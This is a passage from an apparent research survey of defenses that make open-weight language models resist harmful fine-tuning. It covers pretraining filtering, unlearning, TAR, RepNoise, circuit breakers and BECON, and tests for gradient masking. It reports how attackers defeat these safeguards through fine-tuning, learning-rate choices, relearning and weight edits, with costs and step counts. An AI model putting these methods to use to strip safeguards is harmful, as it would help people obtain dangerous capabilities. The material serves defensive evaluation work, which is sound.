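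Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. On the biosecurity questions, the filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each possible answer without being shown the others.

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to remove. They updated all the weights in two runs and used LoRA in two others. They report substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the defenses added after pretraining could withstand.

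Fine-tuning on harmless text is a better test of whether the knowledge is absent, and RepNoise and RMU had both failed it. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the biosecurity scores didn't improve. The same training quickly undid circuit breakers on an unfiltered model.

Attacks on the filtered models' internal activations were surprisingly effective when the model chose among four listed options, but not when it rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attacks taught the model test-taking tricks. This is plausible because choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP biosecurity questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. To make such tricks less useful, they had already dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

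The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology during the final training stage, hoping it would resist correction. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' biosecurity scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing costs would stop few attackers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that good data is more likely to be the bottleneck. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. But the $200,000 includes the cost of writing the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and nobody has measured how much effort a useful attack dataset would take.

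### A much faster relearning attack

The strongly filtered model did much worse when Rosati and colleagues tested it in their relearning comparison. At a learning rate of 0.00001, its accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 steps. At 0.00003, it passed 60% after about 126 steps. At that same rate, ordinary Llama-3.1-8B took about 10 steps to pass 60%, and the TAR-defended model took about 66.

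The difference between 126 steps and 10,000 is probably due more to the training data than to the learning rate, since O'Brien and colleagues used a rate of 0.00002, which lies between the other two rates. They trained on scientific text, whereas Rosati and colleagues trained on practice questions from the benchmark itself, from which a model can also learn the benchmark's format and shortcuts. The filtered model started at 40.8%, below the 46% from always choosing the longest answer, so it could have gained several points without learning any biology.

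The comparison with Llama is also rough. Llama is a different model with a higher starting score (48.2%), and O'Brien and colleagues say their own models are not competitive with other open models of similar size. The unfiltered model they trained alongside the filtered ones would be a better control. Rosati and colleagues don't list its results, but they note that a learning rate of 0.00001 is about the lowest at which it learns effectively. The filtered model's slow progress at that rate is therefore weak evidence about the effect of filtering. The result at 0.00003 is more informative, but that was the highest rate compared, and a higher one might have been faster still.

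Relearning in a few hundred steps would still be a different kind of failure from masking. When a defense masks a weakness, an attacker can succeed with the same data by searching better, as Qi and colleagues did by starting their attack on TAR with smaller steps. With a well-filtered model, the ordinary search works, but the attacker lacks the knowledge. Someone who already has the right documents can teach them to the model, but needs its help less than someone who has nothing.

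The test by Rosati and colleagues doesn't show this cleanly. The practice questions can't have supplied all the facts needed for the test questions, so part of the improvement must have come from shortcuts or from biology the model had learned despite the filter. If the filter let through a lot of relevant biology, the fast recovery is partly the familiar problem of knowledge already in the weights.

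### What filtering doesn't stop

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts. The combination also resisted prompts with worked examples and attacks on activations better than filtering alone. But every combination of defenses failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

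Connecting the model to a search tool has the same effect as pasting in the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for the information may not need the model. This reply is less reassuring for models that can combine many sources and explain how to apply them. Kyle O'Brien, the paper's co-lead author, has since written in a LessWrong post that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and "won't hold up as model capabilities improve."

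Filtering also does little to reduce a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, many of which need no specialist knowledge. Maini and colleagues tried to address this with safety pretraining, which changes the pretraining data, partly by filtering out toxic and harmful text, so that the model behaves more safely from the start. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing several examples could bypass their safeguards.

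O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a few documents, whereas a tendency to be toxic or comply with requests can emerge without any particular document. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model may need some understanding of harmful behavior to avoid it. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet.

A model can still learn to refuse questions about a subject filtered out of its pretraining data, but how well it learns depends on the filtering method. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, then trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained without individual medical words and phrases refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably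 more often. Removing whole medical documents instead produced a model that refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering also removes useful material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) notes that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* has 44% precision when set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. Anthropic has called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces a single model with fixed capabilities. A vaccine researcher therefore gets a model with the same gaps as an anonymous member of the public.

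### Finer filters and larger models

Rathi and Radford's method filters individual tokens, so it removes less of the useful text than filtering whole documents does. A classifier labels each token as medical or not, and the training program either hides the medical tokens behind a placeholder or leaves them visible without training the model to predict them. For the same loss of medical ability, the model lost less ability in biology than it did when whole documents were removed.

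The models had up to 1.8 billion parameters. At that size, the model trained with hidden tokens predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect in larger models.

Resistance to fine-tuning increased much less. At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text to restore the model with hidden tokens as to restore one treated with RMU. The model with filtered documents required only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. As models grew, the attack also took a smaller share of the original training computation, for both filtering and RMU.

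Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect from filtering documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. The drop removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, which was only 8.7 points to begin with. The classifier that did best on artificial examples did not help on real pretraining data. When it was added as a second check, the model scored slightly higher on weapons-related questions than with no filtering at all. The researchers left fine-tuning attacks to future work.

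Shilov and colleagues tried to make training less sensitive to such labeling errors. In their method, Selective Gradient Masking, the developer reserves some of the network's units for the unwanted subject. "Masking" here means zeroing parts of the gradient during training, so that text labeled with that subject can change only the reserved units. After training, the developer sets those units to zero. Unlabeled text on the subject also tends to change mostly the reserved units, so this step removes some of what the model learned from text the classifier missed.

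They tested this by removing biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's original performance on biology took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as with a strict filter. It took 85 million tokens with a weaker filter and 13 million with RMU. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filters the pretraining data and also trains the model against the unwanted subject during pretraining. It first removes the most strongly medical documents, which make up 20% of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker had to train each model on before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model does. "RMU" in the table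 means the filtered model with RMU applied.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering, but both amounts are small, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. Undoing filtering took 0.10 million tokens, about the length of a novel, and undoing DETER took 2.09 million, or 0.01% of the model's original training data.

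Shilov and colleagues' filtered models needed 85 to 92 million tokens, hundreds of times as many as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, so such counts depend heavily on the test. One likely reason for the difference is that Glarou and Jaggi trained on web pages and measured recovery on medical papers. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how medical papers are written, which takes little text.

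Both models were trained without the filtered documents, so their absence can't explain DETER's advantage over filtering. The extra training may have actually removed medical knowledge that the model picked up from the remaining text. Or it may have left the weights at a point from which the model learns medicine slowly, which would be closer to convergence-rate control. Glarou and Jaggi used the fastest learning rate and schedule they found for each model, so a badly chosen step size is unlikely to explain the result, but they don't identify the cause.

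One of their side experiments shows that scores measured before an attack can be misleading. In one version, the ordinary and adversarial training steps shared the optimizer's running record of past gradients. This made the model look far worse at medicine, but nearly all of the extra damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

### Distillation after unlearning

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so applying it to an existing model means repeating pretraining, which is expensive. Lee and colleagues propose a way to get some of the same benefit from a model that has already learned the material. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method, then uses distillation, training a new network with random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The new network learns the behavior the unlearned model still shows, but not the knowledge that unlearning had only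 hidden.

In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, the new networks relearned the missing skill much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. Copying worked less well when the unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic test, RMU had left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, while the best method had left 1.3% and kept 80%.

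Training a new network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly before repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is replaced. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the network starts from random weights. Distillation then repairs the damaged model using the unlearned model's outputs. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and it required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues also report improved resistance on WMDP, but O'Brien and colleagues note that the models Lee's group tested had at most 500 million parameters and that the attacks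 ran for at most 500 steps.

### Filtering in released models

Companies have trained much larger models on filtered data, but their results are weak evidence of how well filtering works. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took OpenAI's filtered gpt-oss and trained it, with web browsing, to be as capable as possible at biology tasks related to creating threats. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. They didn't compare it with an unfiltered version of gpt-oss, so we don't know how much filtering contributed. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b on most of its biology evaluations, so an attacker could use that model instead.

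O'Brien and colleagues say that none of the companies that mention filtering for harmful content explain precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Stella Biderman, a co-author, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies have the resources for this kind of research but are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 31, 2026) explains how the company decided to release two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company wants to find out whether data curation or later training can reduce dangerous capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge without reducing general capabilities. It calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution."

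The company therefore based its case for releasing Inkling on other evidence. It ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. For more capable models, it proposes starting with monitored access or fine-tuning on its own servers, and publishing the weights only when the evidence supports doing so.

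## What the defenses share and where they differ

Most results so far come from tests of one or two defenses at a time, and they are hard to compare because the models, attacks and scoring differ. Two studies put many defenses through common tests. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued the same harmful fine-tuning for three passes through its data. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench, which searches for the most effective settings of each attack on each model.

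### Four kinds of training objective

Zloczower and colleagues sorted fifteen defenses, most of them from 2025 or later, into four templates based on how the training loss represents the future attacker.

Six of the fifteen aim to keep the model safe under any small change to its weights or activations. This is close to adversarial training for images, with the change moved inside the network:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta)$$

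Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed changes, and $L_{\text{align}}$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. RepNoise follows a different template and strips useful structure from the model's activations on harmful text. Look-ahead defenses such as TAR and CTRAP simulate some harmful training and require the model to behave in a chosen way after it. Coupling defenses (SEAM and SDD) link harmful answers to general ability, so that an attacker who trains for harmful answers damages the rest of the model.

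All of these losses assume a limited attacker, such as one who makes a small change or trains for a fixed number of steps. They also stop acting on the weights once the developer releases the model. Zloczower and colleagues therefore expected the protection to fade as training moved the model away from its release point. This is a good reason to doubt such defenses, but it doesn't prove that all of them must fail. Madry and colleagues also trained their image classifiers against a limited attack, and most of the accuracy they reported held up against stronger attacks.

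### Longer training

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vaccine, VAA and an unlearning method follow the small-change template, Booster and CTRAP follow the look-ahead template, and the sixth defense is SDD. The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates. Another model scored how useful the answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1.

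Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 defended runs, counting any increase, however small. The average increase was 0.372 and the smallest was 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

In most of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. So although they describe the defenses as delaying the attack in most cases, the delay was often short, and the extra passes may not be what defeated these defenses.

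The clear exception was VAA on the Zephyr model, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. VAA had already lowered Zephyr's average score on four general benchmarks from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack, which may explain part of the result, since a weaker model gives less useful harmful answers. On Qwen3, the attack on VAA raised harmfulness to 0.363, but it then fell to 0.241 as general ability dropped to 0.255, leaving the attacker with a poor model. CTRAP is meant to make harmful training ruin the model, but on Zephyr general ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501 while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

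The study left out TAR, SEAM and RepNoise, and all its runs used the same dataset and attack objective. Each run used a single random seed, and the choice of seed can greatly affect this kind of defense, as Rosati and colleagues found with RepNoise.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new defense, BECON, and compares it with two of those defenses, TAR and RepNoise. BECON flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so that a small step of harmful training reduces that loss only slightly. It also tries to increase the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier marked as harmful after Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned with LoRA on harmful examples.

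| Defense | 5 passes | 20 passes | 100 passes | 5 passes, learning rate 10 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 54.5% | 54.9% | 55.8% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 15.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 47.9% |

After 100 passes, the models with the three defenses were almost equally harmful. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and they attribute the failures to larger attack budgets. That fits the results for longer training but not the last column, because raising the learning rate takes no extra compute. That result resembles the one-weight model with a flattened loss, where a larger step size made up for the flattening. The comparison also has no undefended model, so it doesn't show how much each defense delayed the attack.

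### Tuned attacks

TamperBench varied the attack as well as its settings. Its nine attacks include several forms of harmful fine-tuning, fine-tuning on harmless data, and changes to internal representations. With lost ability limited to 10%, worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models.

Of the five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR did best, lowering worst-case harmfulness from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 0.45 to about 0.18, on a test where guessing scores roughly 0.10. Hossain and colleagues traced eight points of the drop to answers in the wrong format and the rest to wrong answers. Their harmfulness score also rises when answers are specific and convincing, so some of TAR's gain may come from the model being worse at answering.

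Another of the five, CRL, extends circuit breakers by training the model to separate its representations more sharply. It reduced average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves on three models. With four of the defenses, including Booster, CRL and SDD, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended average on both models for which the study gives this comparison. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The remaining two defenses reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 0.10, and harmfulness after the attacks was still 0.70 or more.

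In the same study, how well a defense appeared to work depended on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues weakened the LoRA fine-tuning attack to at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples, then tuned two of the defenses against it. With the tuned settings, Booster reduced harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defenses.

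Studies also rank the defenses differently. TAR did worst of the three in Nguyen and colleagues' test, but best of five in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. In the latter, fine-tuning succeeded 50.4% of the time against TAR, 56.8% against Vaccine, 71.8% against Booster, 73.4% against SEAM and 75.8% against RepNoise, compared to 76.6% with no defense. One possible reason for the difference is that Nguyen and colleagues attacked with LoRA, and TAR's developers had already found that TAR could not resist LoRA.

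### A diagnosis for each case

If an attack breaks a defense with no more steps, data or retries than an earlier attack that failed, the gradients were masked. If it needed more of any of these, the earlier attack was allowed too few. If it was a kind of attack the defense never addressed, the threat model was too narrow. If the attacker had to supply the missing information, the knowledge was absent from the model.

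| Defense | Claimed mechanism | What the attacker changed | What happened | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Harmful text leads to scrambled activations | Optimizer and starting point of the embedding attack, then 20 answers per request | On Llama-3, success rose from 9.6% to 51.7%, then to 100% | Masked gradients (tentative) |
| RepNoise | Harmful text produces noise-like activations | Order of the examples, training program, number of retries | Almost as harmful as an undefended model | Budget too low, with slight masking |
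| TAR | Training prepares the model for simulated attacks | Gentler first steps, or LoRA | Most of the biosecurity score came back | Masked gradients |
| CTRAP and SDD | Harmful training ruins the model | Added ordinary examples to the training data | The model became harmful and stayed useful | Masked gradients (mild) |
| SEAM | Harmful training ruins the model | Edited out refusals without training | 98% success, compared with 99% on an undefended model | Threat model too narrow |
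| BECON | The harmful loss is flat near the released weights | Higher learning rate, or more passes | Harmful answers rose from 1% to about 50% | Masked gradients and budget too low (developers' tests only) |
| SpecDef | High curvature makes training diverge | Split the stretched matrices into factors | Training worked again | Masked gradients |
| Unidirectional Safety Gate | A rule sets harmful gradients to zero | Nothing so far | Deleting the gate would restore the original model | Masked gradients (judged from the design) |
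| Pretraining filter (*Deep Ignorance*) | The model never saw the material | Trained on the missing subject, or on practice questions | Resisted up to 10,000 steps in one test and about 126 in another | Knowledge mostly absent (tentative) |

Masking and a low attack budget are hard to separate cleanly, because a better learning rate takes no extra compute to use but finding it takes trial runs. TamperBench ran 40 for each pairing of attack and model. If each run is short, as it was for most of these defenses, the search adds little compute. It would add far more against a defense that required thousands of long runs, but nobody has built one.

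The diagnosis for circuit breakers is tentative because Zou and colleagues' attack was weaker than it could have been, even against undefended Llama-3. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found the attack very sensitive to its learning rate, so they switched to an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient. Their manual checks make it less likely that the automated judge's errors explain the 100% figure. One of 20 randomly chosen outputs was a false positive, and three of 20 that the judge had marked harmless were harmful.

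SEAM's diagnosis probably also applies to most of the other defenses in the table. Any defense that leaves the knowledge in place and protects only against training is vulnerable to attacks that don't use training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes this point about the field in general, describing resistance to harmful fine-tuning as an incomplete notion of tamper resistance.

The filter is the only defense for which the evidence suggests that the model lacks the harmful knowledge, and that evidence comes mainly from one family of models with 6.9 billion parameters. TamperBench adds no evidence on this point because it tested only defenses that make models refuse.

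### How weights differ from images

Several of these failures resemble earlier ones in defenses for image classifiers. TAR and the ensemble-diversity defense for image classifiers were both tested with attacks that used the wrong step size. SpecDef and defensive distillation, another image-classifier defense, both changed a scale that the attacker could change back. But protecting model weights differs from protecting image classifiers in ways that affect what a successful defense could look like.

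An attacker on an image classifier had to stay within $\varepsilon$ of the original picture. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that research on attacks against language models is making little progress, point out that an attacker with a model's weights is strictly more powerful, because they can change the input in any way and change the model too. Nobody let attackers change the model in work on image classifiers, since anyone can fine-tune a classifier until it gets everything wrong. Without a bound on the attacker's changes, a guarantee like randomized smoothing's has no obvious equivalent. A proof that no small change to the weights brings harmful answers back would offer little protection, because the attacker can make a large change.

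A second difference can favor the defender, because the attacker needs the tampered model to remain useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, one attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. The self-destructing models are designed to exploit this requirement.

Researchers disagree about how much a defense gains if a successful attack must also preserve the model's general ability. Rando and colleagues say that attackers don't need to preserve it as long as they get the harmful information they want. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* notes that attackers can also keep an untouched copy for ordinary questions and send only harmful requests to the altered one. So a drop in accuracy on history questions, for example, may not matter to them. But a model that can no longer reason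 or write coherently won't be much help with a difficult harmful task, so attackers still need to preserve some of the abilities that a general benchmark tests, though not all of them.

Some researchers think the defender has another advantage, because a safe language model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context, while an image classifier has to label cats correctly and never label guacamole as a cat. Rando and colleagues doubt that this difference makes the problem easy, because an attacker can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions.

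The developer of an open-weight model also has to commit to a defense before release, whereas the owner of an image classifier can replace it after a new attack appears. After release, attackers can study the defense for as long as they like. Zloczower and colleagues argue that training the defense for longer doesn't solve this, because the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the defended model.

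Image researchers eventually found a method that partly worked, adversarial training, which Schwinn and Geisler call one of the few reliable ways to improve robustness. Nothing comparable exists yet for attacks on weights. TAR is the closest attempt, and Tamirisa and colleagues say adversarial training inspired it, but two obstacles make adversarial training hard to copy.

One obstacle is the compute required. An image attack of ten gradient steps makes each training update take roughly ten times as much compute, whereas a simulated fine-tuning attack is itself a training run. Lengthening each of TAR's 750 simulated attacks from 64 steps to 10,000 would raise the total from 48,000 steps to 7.5 million.

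The other obstacle is that training can't cover the full range of weight attacks. In image research, the training and test attacks search the same small set of images, so a network that resists a strong training attack has a fair chance of resisting others. Weight attackers can set the weights to any values and vary the data, optimizer, schedule and choice of trainable parameters. Rando and colleagues note that the space of weights often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of inputs, which also makes it harder for an evaluator to be sure that the gradients are a good guide.

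In one respect, though, attacks on weights are easier to evaluate than attacks on prompts. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) observes that white-box attacks could generally break any undefended image classifier, which made them a reliable measure of robustness. Automated prompt attacks often fail even against undefended language models, so their failure against a defended one is weak evidence that the defense works. Fine-tuning follows a smooth gradient, as image attacks do, and TamperBench's attacks worked on every undefended model, so the failure of a well-tuned fine-tuning attack is worth investigating.

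### Is a delay worth having?

Researchers who work on these defenses mostly accept that a determined attacker will get through. Tamirisa and colleagues propose measuring incremental progress by the number and strength of the attacks a defense withstands. Qi and colleagues, who broke both TAR and RepNoise, still say that such methods show promise for increasing the effort and resources an attack requires, but they object to relying too heavily on the methods in their current state.

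The case for delay is strongest where there is no adversary. In their work on convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety" setting, in which a user might accidentally strip a model's refusals, from a "security" setting with motivated attackers. A modest delay can be enough in the safety setting. Booster's result against 64 steps of mostly harmless training would matter there, and so would CRL's improvement after harmless fine-tuning. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can also benefit from delay, since it controls how long the training runs.

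A motivated attacker can overcome the delays measured so far very cheaply. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000-step attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models cost about $200, or two cents a step. In Rosati and colleagues' relearning test, TAR added between 50 and 100 steps at most of the learning rates where the attack succeeded, which would cost a dollar or two at that price. The price per step varies with batch size and hardware, but the estimate would have to be hundreds of times too low to matter to a serious attacker.

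One skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and upload the result, as has already happened with thousands of models on Hugging Face. A defense therefore has to stop the most capable person who is willing to share, at least until the site takes the copy down. Supporters of the incremental view could defend it by arguing that tampering takes skill as well as money. Many people who download a model have never adjusted a learning rate, and a failed first attempt may be enough to stop them. This argument is weaker when those people can download a copy that someone else has already altered.

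Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved and that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable. Average resistance is useful for estimating how often accidents or casual misuse will happen, but it is a poor guide to whether a dangerous model is safe to release.

Larger models might take more compute to attack, because each training step requires more. The forum post treats this as a crucial open question, since nobody knows how the number of steps needed will change with model size. The evidence so far is not encouraging. TamperBench's preliminary tests on undefended models with 32 and 70 billion parameters found them about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter versions. In Rathi and Radford's much smaller filtered models, undoing the filter also took a smaller share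 of the training compute as the models got larger.

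## Tests that separate real robustness from gradient masking

Outside researchers found most of the weaknesses in these defenses after publication, often by changing one or two settings of the developers' own attacks. The developers could have made many of those changes themselves. The same thing happened with defenses for image models, and researchers in that field drew up lists of symptoms that suggest an attack is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness.

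### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues described five symptoms of masked gradients in 2018:

- Attacks that take one step do better than attacks that take many.
- Attacks without access to the weights do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 or more tries near the original picture, finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss.
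- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

The reasoning is mostly the same in each case. Suppose that everything a weak attacker can try, $A$, is also open to a stronger attacker, whose options are $B$. If $S(x)$ measures how badly option $x$ fools the model, then

$$\max_{x \in A} S(x) \ \le\ \max_{x \in B} S(x) \qquad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B$$

A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack, so if the white-box attack does worse, its search must have missed inputs that work. The third sign is that an attack with no limit sometimes fails, when it should always succeed.

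Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, added many more checks. One is to double the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the attack had not converged. They note that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they cite a case that needed a million. They also recommend plotting the attack's loss, which should mostly fall from step to step, and trying smaller steps if it doesn't.

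A test is faulty if it reports a result that no defense could achieve. For example, an attacker who can change every pixel value by half its full range can turn any picture plain gray, so no classifier should do better than guessing against that attacker. An evaluator should also run the attack on a similar model without the defense, because an attack that fails there provides no evidence that the defense works.

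Carlini and colleagues also recommend that evaluators count a defense as failing on an image if any attack succeeds on it. If one attack fools a classifier on half the images and a second attack fools it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but together they fool it on every image. It makes sense to count harmful requests the same way, because someone with a language model's weights can keep several altered copies and put each request to all of them, though they would still have to work out which copy's answer was right.

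### Why passing the list proves little

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn that a useless defense could satisfy all of it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a real example, parametric noise injection. This defense adds a learned amount of random noise inside an adversarially trained network each time the network runs. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

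Popovic and colleagues compared networks with and without the noise on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. The table shows accuracy under attack for a version that adds the noise to the weights.

| Network | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | Ten-step attack that averages 25 gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 72.2% | 65.4% | Same as ten-step attack |
| With noise | 77.6% | 70.3% | 62.7% |

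The noisy network did worse than the plain one once the attack averaged over the noise, although the noise had first appeared to add about five points of accuracy. The ten-step result came out the same way in all 16 combinations of network, noise and perturbation limit tested.

The noisy network passed the first check because the noise weakened both ordinary attacks. The ten-step attack still beat the one-step attack, as it should, but neither was close to the best attack available. The checks mostly compare attacks with one another, so they can miss a problem that affects all of them. Popovic and colleagues suggest adding gradient averaging to the list but acknowledge that even the longer list may miss some cases.

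A defense against fine-tuning could pass in the same way. If every attack in an evaluation begins at full strength and the defense disrupts that first step, longer runs may still beat shorter ones and larger datasets may still beat smaller ones. A warning sign is useful evidence that something is wrong with the attack, but the absence of all warning signs is much weaker evidence that the attack is sound.

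### From pictures to weights

Most of these checks have a counterpart for attacks that change a model's weights. Counterparts marked "Inferred" in the last column of the table are analogies to the image version and do not come from a paper.

| Symptom in image tests | Counterpart for weights | Origin of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| One step beats many steps | A short, gentle fine-tuning run restores more than a long run at full strength | Inferred |
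| Black-box attack beats white-box attack | An edit without training beats fine-tuning by more than it does on an undefended model | Dombrowski and colleagues run both kinds of attack. The comparison of gaps is inferred |
| Unlimited attack falls short of 100% | Fine-tuning with plentiful harmful data never makes the model as harmful as an undefended one | Inferred |
| Random sampling succeeds | Random noise in the weights, or training on unrelated text, restores the behavior | Qi and colleagues for unrelated text. Inferred for noise |
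| Larger changes don't help | More data, more steps or a higher learning rate doesn't raise harmfulness | Inferred |
| Doubling the steps helps | Harmfulness is still rising when the fine-tuning stops | Inferred |
| The attack's loss doesn't fall steadily | The loss or the gradient spikes in the first few steps | Qi and colleagues |
| The result depends on random choices | The result depends on the seed or the order of the examples | Qi and colleagues |
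| The attack fails on an undefended model | The same fine-tuning fails on an undefended model | Qi and colleagues |
| A change of variables makes the gradients useful | Merging, splitting or rescaling the weight matrices makes fine-tuning work | Rosati and colleagues, in their work on convergence-rate control |

The inequality behind the signs of masking in image models is less reliable here. More fine-tuning can ruin the model, so a longer run is guaranteed to do at least as well as a shorter one only if the attacker saves copies along the way. Different attacks can also target different parts of the model. Editing the model to remove refusals beat fine-tuning even on an undefended Llama, so only an unusually large gap between the two attacks would suggest masking. If harmfulness is still rising when training stops, the more likely problem is that the training budget was too small.

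### Running the tests

An undefended copy of the model is the most useful control. The evaluator should tune the attack separately for the defended and undefended copies, because a defense may work only by changing which attack settings work best. In the one-weight model from the first section, a step size tuned on $w$ failed badly on $u$, although the two files described the same function.

A sweep of learning rates should range from rates too low for the model to learn anything to rates so high that training diverges. If the best result is at the edge of the range, the sweep has to continue. A rate that teaches an undefended model nothing may still work on a defended one with steeper curvature, so the low end needs particular care. The sweep should also vary the optimizer and include both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Dombrowski and colleagues built automatic tuning into their toolkit because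 small changes in settings had broken supposedly tamper-resistant models.

Plotting the loss and gradient size over the first few dozen steps takes almost no extra work, since training software usually records both. The plot can also show what to try next, as it did when Qi and colleagues designed their gentler attack on TAR.

Running several seeds matters because an attacker can discard failures. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $n$ runs all fail is

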